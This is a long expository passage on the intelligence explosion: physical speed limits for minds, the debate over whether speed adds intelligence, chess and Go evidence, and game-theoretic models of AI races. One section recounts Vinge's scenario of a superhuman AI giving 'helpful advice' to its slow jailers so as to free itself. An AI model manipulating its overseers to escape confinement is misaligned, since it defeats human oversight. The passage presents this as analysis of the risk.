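One estimate implies that there is little room to beat the brain's efficiency. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain (2025)* estimates that the brain performs at most 6.24 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second and erases 128 bits in each, which would require at least 2.37 watts at body temperature under Landauer's limit. The brain spends about 3 watts on computing and communication, only about a quarter more than that minimum. Such efficiency would be very surprising in living tissue, and the calculation more likely overstates the minimum by assuming the precision of a digital simulation, which the brain's noisy signals don't have. Even if the minimum were 2.37 watts, one megawatt would allow a speed-up of about 420,000 times.

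Real chips will fall well short of Landauer's limit. To hold a bit reliably against heat, a transistor needs 10 to 100 times the minimum energy, and most of the energy in a modern chip probably goes into charging the wires between transistors. Ho and colleagues took both into account and estimated that CMOS chips could eventually reach about 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> 4-bit operations per joule, give or take a factor of five. By Carlsmith's central estimate, a megawatt would then be enough for a speed-up of 4.7 million.

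The same megawatt would power H100s with about as much computing capacity as 1,400 brains. Compared like for like, Ho and colleagues' limit is about 200 times more efficient than the H100. The efficiency of AI chips had been doubling about every 2.7 years, and at that rate it would reach the limit in the mid-2040s. But the number of operations available does not alone determine how fast a mind could run. Carlsmith warns that his figures assume enough memory and fast enough access to it. He mentions a researcher who lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store all the connections in his simulated brain, so he had to regenerate its anatomy at every time step.

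Reversible computing is the known exception to Landauer's limit, which applies only to operations that lose information. An ordinary AND gate loses information because an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. A Toffoli gate has three inputs and three outputs. It passes the first two through unchanged and flips the third only when the first two are both 1, so anyone with the outputs can recover the inputs. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can run on reversible steps like this one. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms (2016)* points out that current theory sets no minimum on the energy such a computation uses up. AMD's Piledriver processors of 2012 applied part of the idea by recovering some of the energy in their clock signal, and saved 24%.

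Reversible computing could make the limits in the table much too low, but it would help throughput more than serial speed. Reversible circuits waste little energy only when they change gradually, and they waste more as they run faster, so they would be an energy-efficient way to run a vast number of slow minds. They also make errors, and erasing those still takes energy.

### How far the signals have to travel

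The energy calculation leaves out the time signals take to travel between the machine's parts. No signal travels faster than light, which crosses 10 cm, somewhat less than the width of a brain, in 0.33 nanoseconds. A signal in a fast nerve fibre travels at about 100 metres a second, so it takes about a millisecond to cover the same distance, three million times as long.

Suppose that each step of thought requires one signal to cross the whole mind, and that the step takes a brain one millisecond. The size of the machine then sets the largest possible speed-up:

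| Width of the machine | Time for light to cross | Largest speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0.33 nanoseconds | 3 million |
| 30 cm | 1 nanosecond | 1 million |
| 300 metres (a large data centre) | 1 microsecond | 1,000 |
| 300 km | 1 millisecond | 1 |

A mind spread over a continent would think more slowly than a person, however many chips it had. The figures overstate machines' speed advantage because light in an optical fibre travels at only two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, and every switch adds a delay. But they also understate it, because many of the brain's fibres carry signals far more slowly than 100 metres a second.

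Spreading chips out makes them easy to cool but lengthens every signal's journey, which is why the machine's size matters so much. For a mind to run a million times faster than a human one, the whole machine has to fit within 30 cm. The million or so H100s that such a mind would need use 700 megawatts and contain more than 800 square metres of silicon. Ho and colleagues' most efficient chips would reduce the power to about 3.4 megawatts. In a 30 cm cube, each square centimetre of surface would still have to give off seven times as much heat as a square centimetre of an H100, although coolant flowing through the inside would help.

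A machine can avoid part of this delay by not sending signals across its full width at every step. If only one step in a hundred needed a signal from the far side of the data centre, the limit would rise from 1,000 to about 100,000, provided the other 99 steps were fast enough. The brain is organised somewhat like this, with far more short connections than long ones. The thousandfold limit therefore applies only to a machine that fills a data centre and sends signals across it at every step. But adding more buildings full of chips is still a poor way to make a single mind think faster.

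### Why clock rates levelled off

Clock rates stopped rising around 2005 because of heat, not because chips had reached any of these limits. An H100 runs at 1.83 gigahertz, or 1.83 billion cycles a second. By the Margolus–Levitin theorem, a switch that used no more energy than kT could flip about 14,000 times as often.

When Yudkowsky wrote in 1996 that computer power doubled every two years, clock rates were rising at about that pace. Intel's 486 processor ran at 33 megahertz in 1990, and by the end of 2004 the fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz, about 115 times as fast. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM had explained in 1974 how this was possible. A transistor that switches on every cycle uses power

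P = CV²f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it takes to raise its voltage by one volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock rate. If engineers halve every length in the transistor and also halve the voltage, the capacitance halves and the transistor can switch twice as fast. Its power falls to a quarter. Four such transistors fit into the space of one old one, so the chip gives off no more heat than before. This rule is called Dennard scaling, and for about thirty years it gave the industry more transistors and faster ones at the same time.

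It depended on lowering the voltage with each generation:

| After every length is halved | Voltage halved as well | Voltage unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Clock rate | 2 | 2 |
| Power per transistor | 1/4 | 1 |
| Transistors per unit of area | 4 | 4 |
| Heat per unit of area | 1 | 4 |

By about 2005, engineers could no longer lower the supply voltage as quickly as before. A transistor turns on at a threshold voltage, which has to fall along with the supply voltage or the transistor becomes slow. But transistors never turn off completely, and lowering the threshold makes them leak more current. At room temperature, even an ideal transistor of the usual kind leaks ten times as much for every 60 millivolts taken off the threshold, so a cut of 300 millivolts multiplies the leak by 100,000. The 60-millivolt figure comes from the thermal motion of electrons, so better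 manufacturing cannot reduce it. Temperature, which also appears in Landauer's formula, was therefore already limiting chip design, although chips used millions of times more energy than his minimum.

Ho and colleagues cite figures showing that leakage grew from about 0.01% of the power used for switching, when the smallest features on a chip were a micrometre across, to roughly 10% when they were a tenth of that size. Industry forecasters in the early 2000s expected leakage to become the largest use of power by the end of the decade. It didn't, because manufacturers introduced a new shape of transistor that leaks far less. This allowed the number of transistors to keep growing, but supply voltage did not resume falling at its old rate. It is still about 0.7 volts, compared with a little over one volt in 2005.

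Intel cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 in 2004 and turned to chips with several processors side by side. The fastest desktop processors now reach about 6 gigahertz in short bursts, roughly 1.6 times the rate of 2005. If the old doubling had continued, they would run at more than 5,000 gigahertz. Server and AI chips have slower clocks than the Pentium 4 did. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* gives a 15-core Intel Xeon at 2.8 gigahertz as its example of a leading processor. The H100, an AI chip, has less than half the Pentium 4's clock rate but 80 billion transistors, more than 400 times as many as the Pentium 4.

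Wires have also helped to limit clock rates. A thinner wire has higher resistance, and its capacitance doesn't fall enough to compensate, so signals take longer to get through it. Ho and colleagues found that the capacitance of a given length of chip wiring had not fallen between 2007 and 2022.

The premise that speed doubles every two years was roughly true when Yudkowsky used it, but it stopped being true less than ten years later. The number of operations a chip can do at once kept growing. That gives the speed explosion more researchers, as in Solomonoff's model, but not the faster researchers that Yudkowsky's model requires.

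Serial speed also depends on how much work a chip does in each clock cycle, and designers have found ways to do several times more per cycle than the Pentium 4 did. A single step of thought may contain millions of small operations that don't depend on one another, and extra transistors can finish the step sooner by doing them side by side. This works well for the large multiplications inside a language model, until fetching data or waiting for other chips takes up most of the time. Parallel hardware can therefore make one mind faster, but only up to a limit that depends on how much of its work has to happen in order.

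### The part that stays slow

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made the general argument in 1967, when he doubted that adding processors would speed up most programs by very much. If a fraction p of a job can run s times faster and the rest cannot be sped up, the whole job runs faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

However large s becomes, S never exceeds 1/(1 − p). This is Amdahl's law, and it applies to a research project as well as to a program.

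Take a project that lasts ten months, of which nine go on thinking and one on waiting for physical experiments. Here p is 0.9, so no speed of thought can make the project more than ten times faster:

| Speed-up of the thinking | Length of the project | Speed-up of the project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 months | 1 |
| 10 | 1.9 months | 5.3 |
| 100 | 1.09 months | 9.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 month and 24 seconds | just under 10 |

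A 100-fold speedup gives almost all of the benefit. Experiments then take up 92% of the time, and a mind 10,000 times faster still would save less than three more days.

The law applies to a fixed job, so it underestimates the possible speedup if a fast mind could find quicker experiments, as Loosemore suggested. If the waiting fell from a month to a week, the limit on the speedup would rise from about 10 to about 40. The mind would have to achieve this by choosing its experiments well, because thinking faster does not shorten the ones it still has to run.

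## Whether speed makes a mind smarter, and whether ability levels off near the human level, 1993–2017

Choosing experiments well takes judgement, and a mind that thinks a thousand times faster doesn't necessarily have better judgement. It may only reach the same conclusions sooner. Since the 1990s, philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed about how much speed adds to a mind's ability, and about whether machine ability might level off near ours however fast the machines run. Chess and Go have supplied some evidence on the second question.

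### A dog's mind at high speed

Vinge raised the question of speed in 1993 while arguing that nobody could safely confine a superhuman machine. He compared the machine's position to being locked in your house by jailers who think a million times more slowly than you do. He had little doubt that within some years of your own time you would come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. Five years of planning would take less than three minutes by the jailers' clock.

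Vinge called a sped-up human-equivalent mind weakly superhuman. Strong superhumanity would be more than that, though he found it hard to say what. To show the difference, he imagined speeding up a dog's mind and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He added that we might see something different if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

Writers usually cite the dog to show that speed helps little, while Vinge's prisoner shows that it can help a great deal. The two examples are consistent because speed only lets a mind do sooner what it could eventually do anyway. A person with years to spare can plan an escape, so a fast enough person can plan one in minutes, but a dog could not plan one however fast it thought.

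Bostrom's speed superintelligence is a mind of Vinge's weak kind. In the passage that Milan reproduces, a simulated brain running 10,000 times as fast as a human one could also read a book in a few seconds, and one running a million times as fast could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

Nobody knows whether a thousand years of one mind's work would be worth as much as a thousand years of a university's. The reading group's notes in *Superintelligence 5* suggest that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can do, at least as well. They mention the objection that a group has more varied knowledge and approaches, and reply that one fast system could use varied approaches at different times. Vinge was less confident about long solitary thought. He expected a weakly superhuman machine to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. For a machine running a million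 times faster than a human mind, three weeks would be nearly 60,000 years. In *Technological Singularity*, a revised version of the essay, Vinge (1993) wrote that a mind that never grew would look more like "a repeating tape loop" than a person after a few thousand years. An operator could restore the machine from a saved copy every morning, but it would then forget the previous day's work unless it had left itself notes.

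In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) used the dog to argue against runaway progress. He wrote that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess, and that human intelligence depends on many things besides speed, including years of experience and training. Yampolskiy answered that nobody has tried the experiment. He thought a dog might learn to play a decent game with thousands of years of training, because its brain is a neural network much like ours. He also pointed out that an Intel 286, a processor from the 1980s, is too slow to recognise live speech but could do it if it ran faster.

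The processor is a poor comparison for the dog because it will run any program that fits in its memory, and human engineers have already written programs for recognising speech. Nobody can load a chess program into a dog, so it would have to learn the game with about half a billion cortical neurons, compared with a person's 16 billion, and speed doesn't add neurons. Yampolskiy concedes that the matter remains speculation until somebody tests an accurately simulated dog.

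### A fast mind seen from inside and outside

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tries to work out who would notice a speed-up. He imagines a society of software people living in a simulated world, then supposes that the computer running it becomes more powerful.

If the extra power speeds up the people and their surroundings equally, they notice no change, because their clocks, conversations and thoughts all speed up together. If they can see the real world, the people in it seem slower but no less intelligent. Outside observers see the simulated people speed up, but they don't seem more intelligent either. For a while the observers can record the simulated society and replay it in slow motion, but they fall further and further behind. At a factor of 1,000, a team watching around the clock would need about six weeks to follow what happens in one hour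 of real time. Hutter thinks that a society running extremely fast would eventually look like noise to outsiders, because maximally compressed data looks random. Even then, neither side would necessarily have seen anyone become more intelligent.

A fast AI in the ordinary world, by contrast, has surroundings that do not speed up with it. Hutter argues that it would have more time to think about each observation and should make better decisions. It would also get less new information per hour of its own thought, and there may be a limit to how much it can learn from a limited set of facts, however long it thinks. If the surroundings sped up and the thinker didn't, the thinker would have more information but less time to consider it, like an office worker whose slow colleagues suddenly answered every question immediately.

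Extra computing power could also be used to add more people to the simulated world. Each person would be no cleverer than before, though the society might invent things faster. Hutter mentions that ant colonies seem more intelligent than single ants, but he sees no clear sign that larger groups of people make better decisions.

He doesn't conclude that speed and intelligence are unrelated. Some programs, such as chess engines, give a usable answer at once and a better one if they have longer to work. Computer scientists call these anytime algorithms, and a faster processor lets them give a better answer by any deadline. Other programs give the same answer however long they run, and a dog faced with a chess problem is closer to this kind.

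### Chalmers's argument for going past human level

David Chalmers had already tried to separate the two ideas. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, counts greater speed with no other change as no increase in intelligence, and so he needs a separate argument that machines would become more intelligent than people. It has three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
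2. Soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. Soon after that there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

Each premise applies only if no war, decision to stop, or other obstacle keeps people or machines from using their abilities. He uses "soon" to mean within decades.

The second premise bears most directly on whether ability levels off near the human level. Chalmers supports it with the idea of an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve so that it produces more intelligent ones. Having children is not such a method, because parents can't make their children more intelligent by getting better at conceiving them. Copying a human brain into software isn't one either, because better copying makes the copy more accurate but not more intelligent, although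 a fast copy could help with the research. But programmers can nearly always improve a program, and if a learning process produces a human-level machine, researchers can probably improve the process or run it for longer. Chalmers therefore expects the first human-level AI either to come from an extendible method or to lead to one soon.

Walsh asked why anyone should expect the improvement to come soon. He wrote that progress in learning algorithms has been slow and difficult, and that they often reach a level of performance on a task that no adjustment can raise. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had recently made great advances, but these came mostly from larger networks and more data, and the algorithms had not improved themselves. This is a good objection to the idea that a learning machine will redesign its own learning. It is a weaker objection to Chalmers's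 second premise, because building larger networks and training them on more data also extends the method.

Chalmers bases the third premise on Good's argument that better machines design better machines. He considers three structural obstacles to it. Humans might already be near the upper limit of possible intelligence. Higher levels might exist, but designers as intelligent as we are might be unable to reach them. Or each generation might improve on the last by less and less, which is the weakness in Good's argument described earlier. Chalmers thinks this last obstacle is the most serious. In his example, the gains start at 10% and halve each time, so intelligence would level off about 21% above its starting point.

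He answers that small differences in ability can have large effects. Alan Turing's design ability, he says, was not so far above the average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries remained to be made. It tells us little about the hundredth generation. Thorstad adds that Turing probably had more intelligent contemporaries who were much worse at designing computers, so the example doesn't show that more intelligence brings a proportionate gain in design ability.

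Thorstad is right about Turing, but Chalmers has another reply that doesn't depend on him. A limited increase in intelligence together with a large increase in speed would still have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. If each generation is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, the tenth is about 1,000 times as fast and 2.6 times as intelligent (supposing that intelligence can be multiplied in this way). Most of that change is in speed. Even if the gains in intelligence stopped at 21%, the result would be a very fast and very able colleague. (Chalmers himself thought that a lack of motivation was likelier to prevent all this than any structural obstacle.)

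### Whether people are near the top

Walsh suggested that intelligence might have limits of its own, apart from those of physics. His example is Dunbar's number, which links primates' brain size to the size of their social groups and implies that people can maintain between 100 and 250 stable relationships. He saw no reason to think that human intelligence is at or near its limit, or that the limit must be far above us. The technology writer Kevin Kelly went further in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, asking what evidence there is that humans are not the limit.

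Chalmers argues that it would be a surprising coincidence if evolution had recently reached the highest possible intelligence. This makes a general limit at the human level improbable, though some tasks besides tic-tac-toe leave little room for improvement. AI Impacts lists choosing lunch from a menu and writing down a phone number as examples.

Hutter and Shane Legg defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They measured it by an average score between 0 and 1, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI, an imaginary agent with unlimited computing power, gets the highest possible score, so intelligence has a ceiling under this definition. No real computer can run AIXI, but real machines could come ever closer to it. Hutter doubts that people are already near the ceiling, but says he cannot rule it out.

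A ceiling of this sort may matter less than it seems. Suppose three chess programs score 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 on a scale where perfect play scores 1. On a graph, these scores would appear to level off. Measured by 1/(1 − score), the same programs get 10, 100 and 1,000. Hutter uses this formula to show how a change of scale can turn levelling off into an explosion, though he considers the original scale more plausible. He adds that a tiny advantage near the top could still decide which agent survives, just as a split second can decide a race.

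Most of Thorstad's case is about how fast machine intelligence will grow. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that they will then quickly go far beyond it. He argues that good ideas get harder to find, in medicine as well as in chip research. In the 1950s the American drug regulator approved more than forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, but in the 2000s it approved fewer than one. He also argues that ability grows much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would claim that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

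Yampolskiy replies to such arguments that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which eventually passes any number. But the series takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20. At one improvement a day, a machine would need 34 years to reach the first and about 746,000 years to reach the second. Growth that has no limit in mathematics can therefore still have one in practice. But neither Thorstad's examples nor Walsh's give any reason why the slowdown should come at the human level in particular, and Walsh himself expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years.

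### What happened in chess and Go

In February 1996 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, beat IBM's Deep Blue by 4–2. In May 1997 an improved Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million positions a second, beat him by 3½–2½. IBM turned down a rematch and retired the machine. IBM therefore stopped at about the level of the best human, but other developers' chess programs kept improving. In 2005 a machine called Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's top ten players, by 5½–½. In 2006 Deep Fritz, a program that anyone could buy, beat the new world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, by 4–2 while examining only about 8 million positions a second.

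The best chess engines now have ratings of around 3,600 on lists that compare engines with one another, while the highest human rating ever recorded is 2,882. The engine and human rating scales don't match exactly, but a 700-point lead would mean an expected score of about 98%.

Go took longer. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which first learned to predict the moves in human games, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. A later version, AlphaGo Master, beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in May 2017. DeepMind then withdrew AlphaGo from competition but continued the research. In October 2017 it published AlphaGo Zero, which was given only the rules, started with random moves and learned by playing against itself. AlphaZero followed in December and used the same method for chess and shogi (Japanese chess)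 as well as Go.

| Program and training time | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | AlphaGo Master | 89–11 |
| AlphaZero at chess, 9 hours | Stockfish, a leading chess engine | 28 wins, 72 draws |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after about four hours of training. Critics objected that their first match gave Stockfish too little memory and a fixed minute for every move. A year later, DeepMind published the results of a fairer match of 1,000 games, in which AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6.

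These programs allow a rough test of what speed buys. Chess programmers have a rule of thumb that doubling an engine's speed adds something like 50 to 70 rating points, and less for the strongest engines. At 50 points, a thousandfold speed-up is worth about 500, which would turn an even match into an expected score of about 95%. Thinking time also did a great deal for AlphaGo Zero. Its network had a rating of 3,055 when it played the first move that it favoured, a little below the version that beat Fan Hui. With five seconds to look ahead before each move, the rating rose to 5,185. (These ratings are on DeepMind's own scale for Go.)

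But judging positions well mattered more than examining them quickly. AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess while examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's roughly 70 million. It won by judging positions better, though it also did far more arithmetic on each one, so this was not a small computer beating a large one. AlphaZero learned that judgement through extensive practice. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its first three days, while a professional who played ten games a day for fifty years would finish about 180,000. Many of AlphaGo Zero's games ran in parallel, so the gain came from throughput as well as serial speed.

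### How long machines took to cross the human range

AI Impacts has estimated how long programs took to rise from the level of a weak human player to that of a very strong one. Its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts the human range at a rating of about 800. AI Impacts has also made estimates for Go (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020), the fast computer war game StarCraft (*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, 2020), and recognising objects in photographs (AI Impacts, 2020).

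| Task | Range | Time to cross it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 21 years |
| Recognising images | Untrained to trained human | 3 years |

Chess programs kept improving for about 11 years after they became superhuman, up to the time of the study. This dates superhuman chess to about 2009, well after Deep Blue's narrow win. Go programs kept improving for three years after becoming superhuman. Progress did not stop in any of these games when programs reached the level of the best human players.

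The long times in the table describe whole fields of research, but a single training run can be much quicker. AlphaZero began its chess training knowing only the rules, and four hours later it was better than Stockfish, having passed through the entire human range. Developers who wanted to stop at human level in chess would have had decades to prepare, but only a few hours to act once that run had started.

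### How far the games can guide us

Games are an unusually easy place for computers to surpass human level. The rules are exact, so a computer can simulate the game perfectly. Practice requires only electricity, and it is clear who won. A scientist has none of these advantages, and may wait months to learn that an idea was wrong. Low stakes also made it easy for developers to continue past human level. Nobody expected a better chess engine to harm anyone, and no government considered forbidding one. Games therefore show that human level need not be a ceiling, but they are weak evidence about whether developers would continue when doing so was dangerous or illegal.

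Edward Felten, who wrote the Princeton CITP post on chess ratings, draws a different lesson from them. He thinks the returns from designing better machines might diminish as steeply as those from extra computing power in chess. He gives a simple model in which the growth of intelligence is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence. Over a time T, intelligence then grows roughly as T log T, barely faster than a straight line. He finds this kind of diminishing return very plausible for machine design, though he says we can't know for sure.

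His model would rule out an explosion, but not a steady climb past human ability. Chess ratings in his graph rose in a nearly straight line, which did not bend when programs overtook the best human players. If chess engines are now reaching a limit, the game itself imposes it, because perfect play probably leads to a draw and no amount of intelligence can do better against it. The strongest engines draw so often that match organisers make them start from unbalanced positions.

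### Models that learn from human text

AlphaZero never saw a human game, so nothing in its training gave the human level any special role. Language models, by contrast, first learn by predicting the next token in text written mostly by people, and a perfect prediction of what a person would write includes the person's mistakes. On this argument, their ability should level off at about the human level.

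A model trained only to imitate people can still somewhat outperform them. In 2024, Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a model on chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000, and it played at about 1,500 when they had it choose only the moves it gave the highest probability. The players made different mistakes, so the move most of them would choose was often better than any single player's choice. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 showed no such gain. Averaging people's choices removes errors that vary from person to person, but it cannot correct an error that everyone makes or produce an idea that nobody has had.

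To compare imitation with practice, DeepMind trained a network similar to AlphaGo Zero's to predict the moves of strong human players. This network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

Developers now use practice to train language models too, on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes many attempts at a problem, and a program marks each final answer as right or wrong. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kind of reasoning that led to right answers, and the process repeats with new problems. The model starts with what it learned from human text, but the mark depends on the answer, so a method that no person has used can earn full marks. The model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, but if it solves one once in a thousand attempts, ten thousand attempts will give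 it about ten successes to learn from.

A checker can also help without further training. In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to a computer program, another program scores the results, and the best versions become the basis for new proposals. One of its problems was to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size in eleven dimensions. The record was 592, and AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, which was a small improvement on a narrow problem but appeared in no text from before 2025. A computer can check that the spheres don't overlap, so nobody had to trust a model's opinion of the answer.

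Persuasion can also be measured, by asking people for their opinions before and after a conversation. Each trial takes up a person's time, so a model can't practise millions of times in three days, as AlphaGo Zero did, unless its developer measures the effect of conversations that customers are already having. The measure also rewards persuasive arguments whether they are true or false. The case for levelling off near human ability is strongest for questions such as whether a treaty will last or a theory is worth ten years of work. The outcome is known too late to train on, so models have to learn mainly from what people have written and from people's ratings of the models' answers.

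## Why rivalry was expected to carry development past human level, 1993–2022

Chess engines passed the best human players because programmers kept working on them, even after IBM retired Deep Blue. If nothing in the technology holds machines at the human level, they will stay there only if everyone able to go further decides to stop. Vinge thought in 1993 that this would never happen. If superhuman machines were possible, he wrote, progress towards them would continue even if every government understood the threat and feared it. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law or custom forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

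He took the same view of safety rules, arguing that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able, so competition would favour the more dangerous machines. He did think people had some influence over how development past human level would begin, and compared them to someone who sets off an avalanche and can at least choose where to push.

Vinge gave no example of a ban that had failed in this way, and the only bans he mentioned came from fiction. His argument also requires a "someone else" who is able and willing to build the machine and is not far behind.

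### Two ways people might stop

Chalmers took the possibility of stopping more seriously. He used the term "motivational defeaters" for obstacles that come from what people or machines want, rather than from wars or energy shortages. One is disinclination, where those who could build a more intelligent machine don't want to. The other is active prevention, where somebody stops them by legal, financial or military means. Either could come before human-level AI, just after it (as in a decision to stop at human level), or on the way from slightly superhuman machines to superintelligence.

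Disinclination can stop development only if everyone able to continue it is unwilling. Prevention can stop even people who are eager to continue, but someone must be strong enough to enforce it, and Chalmers doubted that anyone could do so indefinitely. He added that the machines might decline to build successors, because of how people designed them or because they saw no benefit to themselves.

An opponent could reply that a single superhuman machine with a strong wish to build better ones would be enough to restart the process. Chalmers agreed, provided that this machine came first, since any others that already existed might be able to control it. He thought motivational defeaters were the most likely obstacle to superintelligence, but that it was far from obvious there would be any. He also expected financial, intellectual and military competition to push developers towards ignoring constraints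 on their designs.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Neither Vinge nor Chalmers calculated how strong this push would be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small mathematical model of it. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has five quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
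- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- µ is the highest possible capability. When it is large, skill matters more than risk-taking.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is the enmity between teams, from 0 to 1.

The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

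The authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. But the team also becomes more likely to ruin a victory that it would have had anyway, which costs it ε/n. At equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

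se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, up to the same maximum, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

Take two teams, A and B, with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2. A's capability is 1.5 and B's is 1.1.

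| What the teams know | A's safety | B's safety | Scores | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.1 | 0 |
| Their own capability | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.75 and 0.55 | 25% |
| Both capabilities | 0.4 | 0 | 1.1 and 1.1 (A just ahead) | 60% |

In the last row, A cannot be any safer without risking defeat. If it chose a safety of 0.5, B could win with a safety just under 0.1. B would prefer the resulting chance of success, almost 10%, to a victory for A, which it values at nothing. A wins in all three rows, so the extra knowledge changes only how dangerous its victory is.

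The next table gives the average risk over all the capabilities the teams might have, with µ still at 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Know nothing | Know their own capability | Know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity never makes the race safer, and ignorance is always the safest condition. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability. In that case the weak teams take the risks, and the most capable team is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 4, for example, the risk is about 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge if enmity and µ are both low.

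Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to the case of complete ignorance, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. If so, the race should become more dangerous as teams get closer to the goal and learn where they stand.

The model cannot be used to determine whether anyone would stop, because no team in it has that option. Even a team that chooses complete safety is still trying to build the machine.

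### Stop or continue

Suppose instead that two developers have reached human-level AI and each must decide whether to go further. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, gives payoffs that fit this choice. She starts with an ordinary arms race in which a player loses one unit by building, and a player who builds alone takes all ten of the other's units. In the tables below, A's payoff comes first.

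With no risk of disaster:

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| **A continues** | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A gets more by continuing, and the same is true for B. So they both continue and each lose a unit, although they would have been better off if both had stopped.

Grace then adds a 50% chance that everyone loses everything if anybody builds:

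| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **A continues** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Now A does best by copying B. If B stops, A prefers to stop, and if B continues, A prefers to continue. Game theorists call this an assurance game. The best outcome for both is to stop together, but stopping alone is the worst, so each needs to trust the other. (If continuing together were worse than stopping alone, neither would have a reason to follow a rival who went on.)

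With Grace's payoffs, the choice is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of disaster is below 45% and an assurance game between 45% and 90%. Above 90%, each player does better by stopping whatever the other does. Grace says she made up the numbers, and the lower boundary depends heavily on them. If the loss from a disaster is 100 units instead of ten, the assurance game begins at a risk of about 8%. The upper boundary stays at 90%, because in this game a player who stops alone does nothing to reduce the danger from the one who continues. A worse disaster therefore gives each player more reason to stop only if the other stops too.

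The greater the loss from a disaster, the less sure A needs to be that B will stop too. With a 50% risk and a loss of ten, A should stop only if it is more than 80% sure that B will. With a loss of 100, 8% is enough.

Both tables assume that stopping together is better than continuing together. This makes sense for weapons, since building them may leave neither side ahead, but AI is also a product that people want to buy. In the game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both choose the unsafe option earn 2 each per round, while two who both play safe earn 1. Without any danger, both would prefer to race, and there would be no dilemma. Playing safe together earns them more only if the maximum risk of losing everything is above about 13%, and even then the unsafe option is more tempting in every round.

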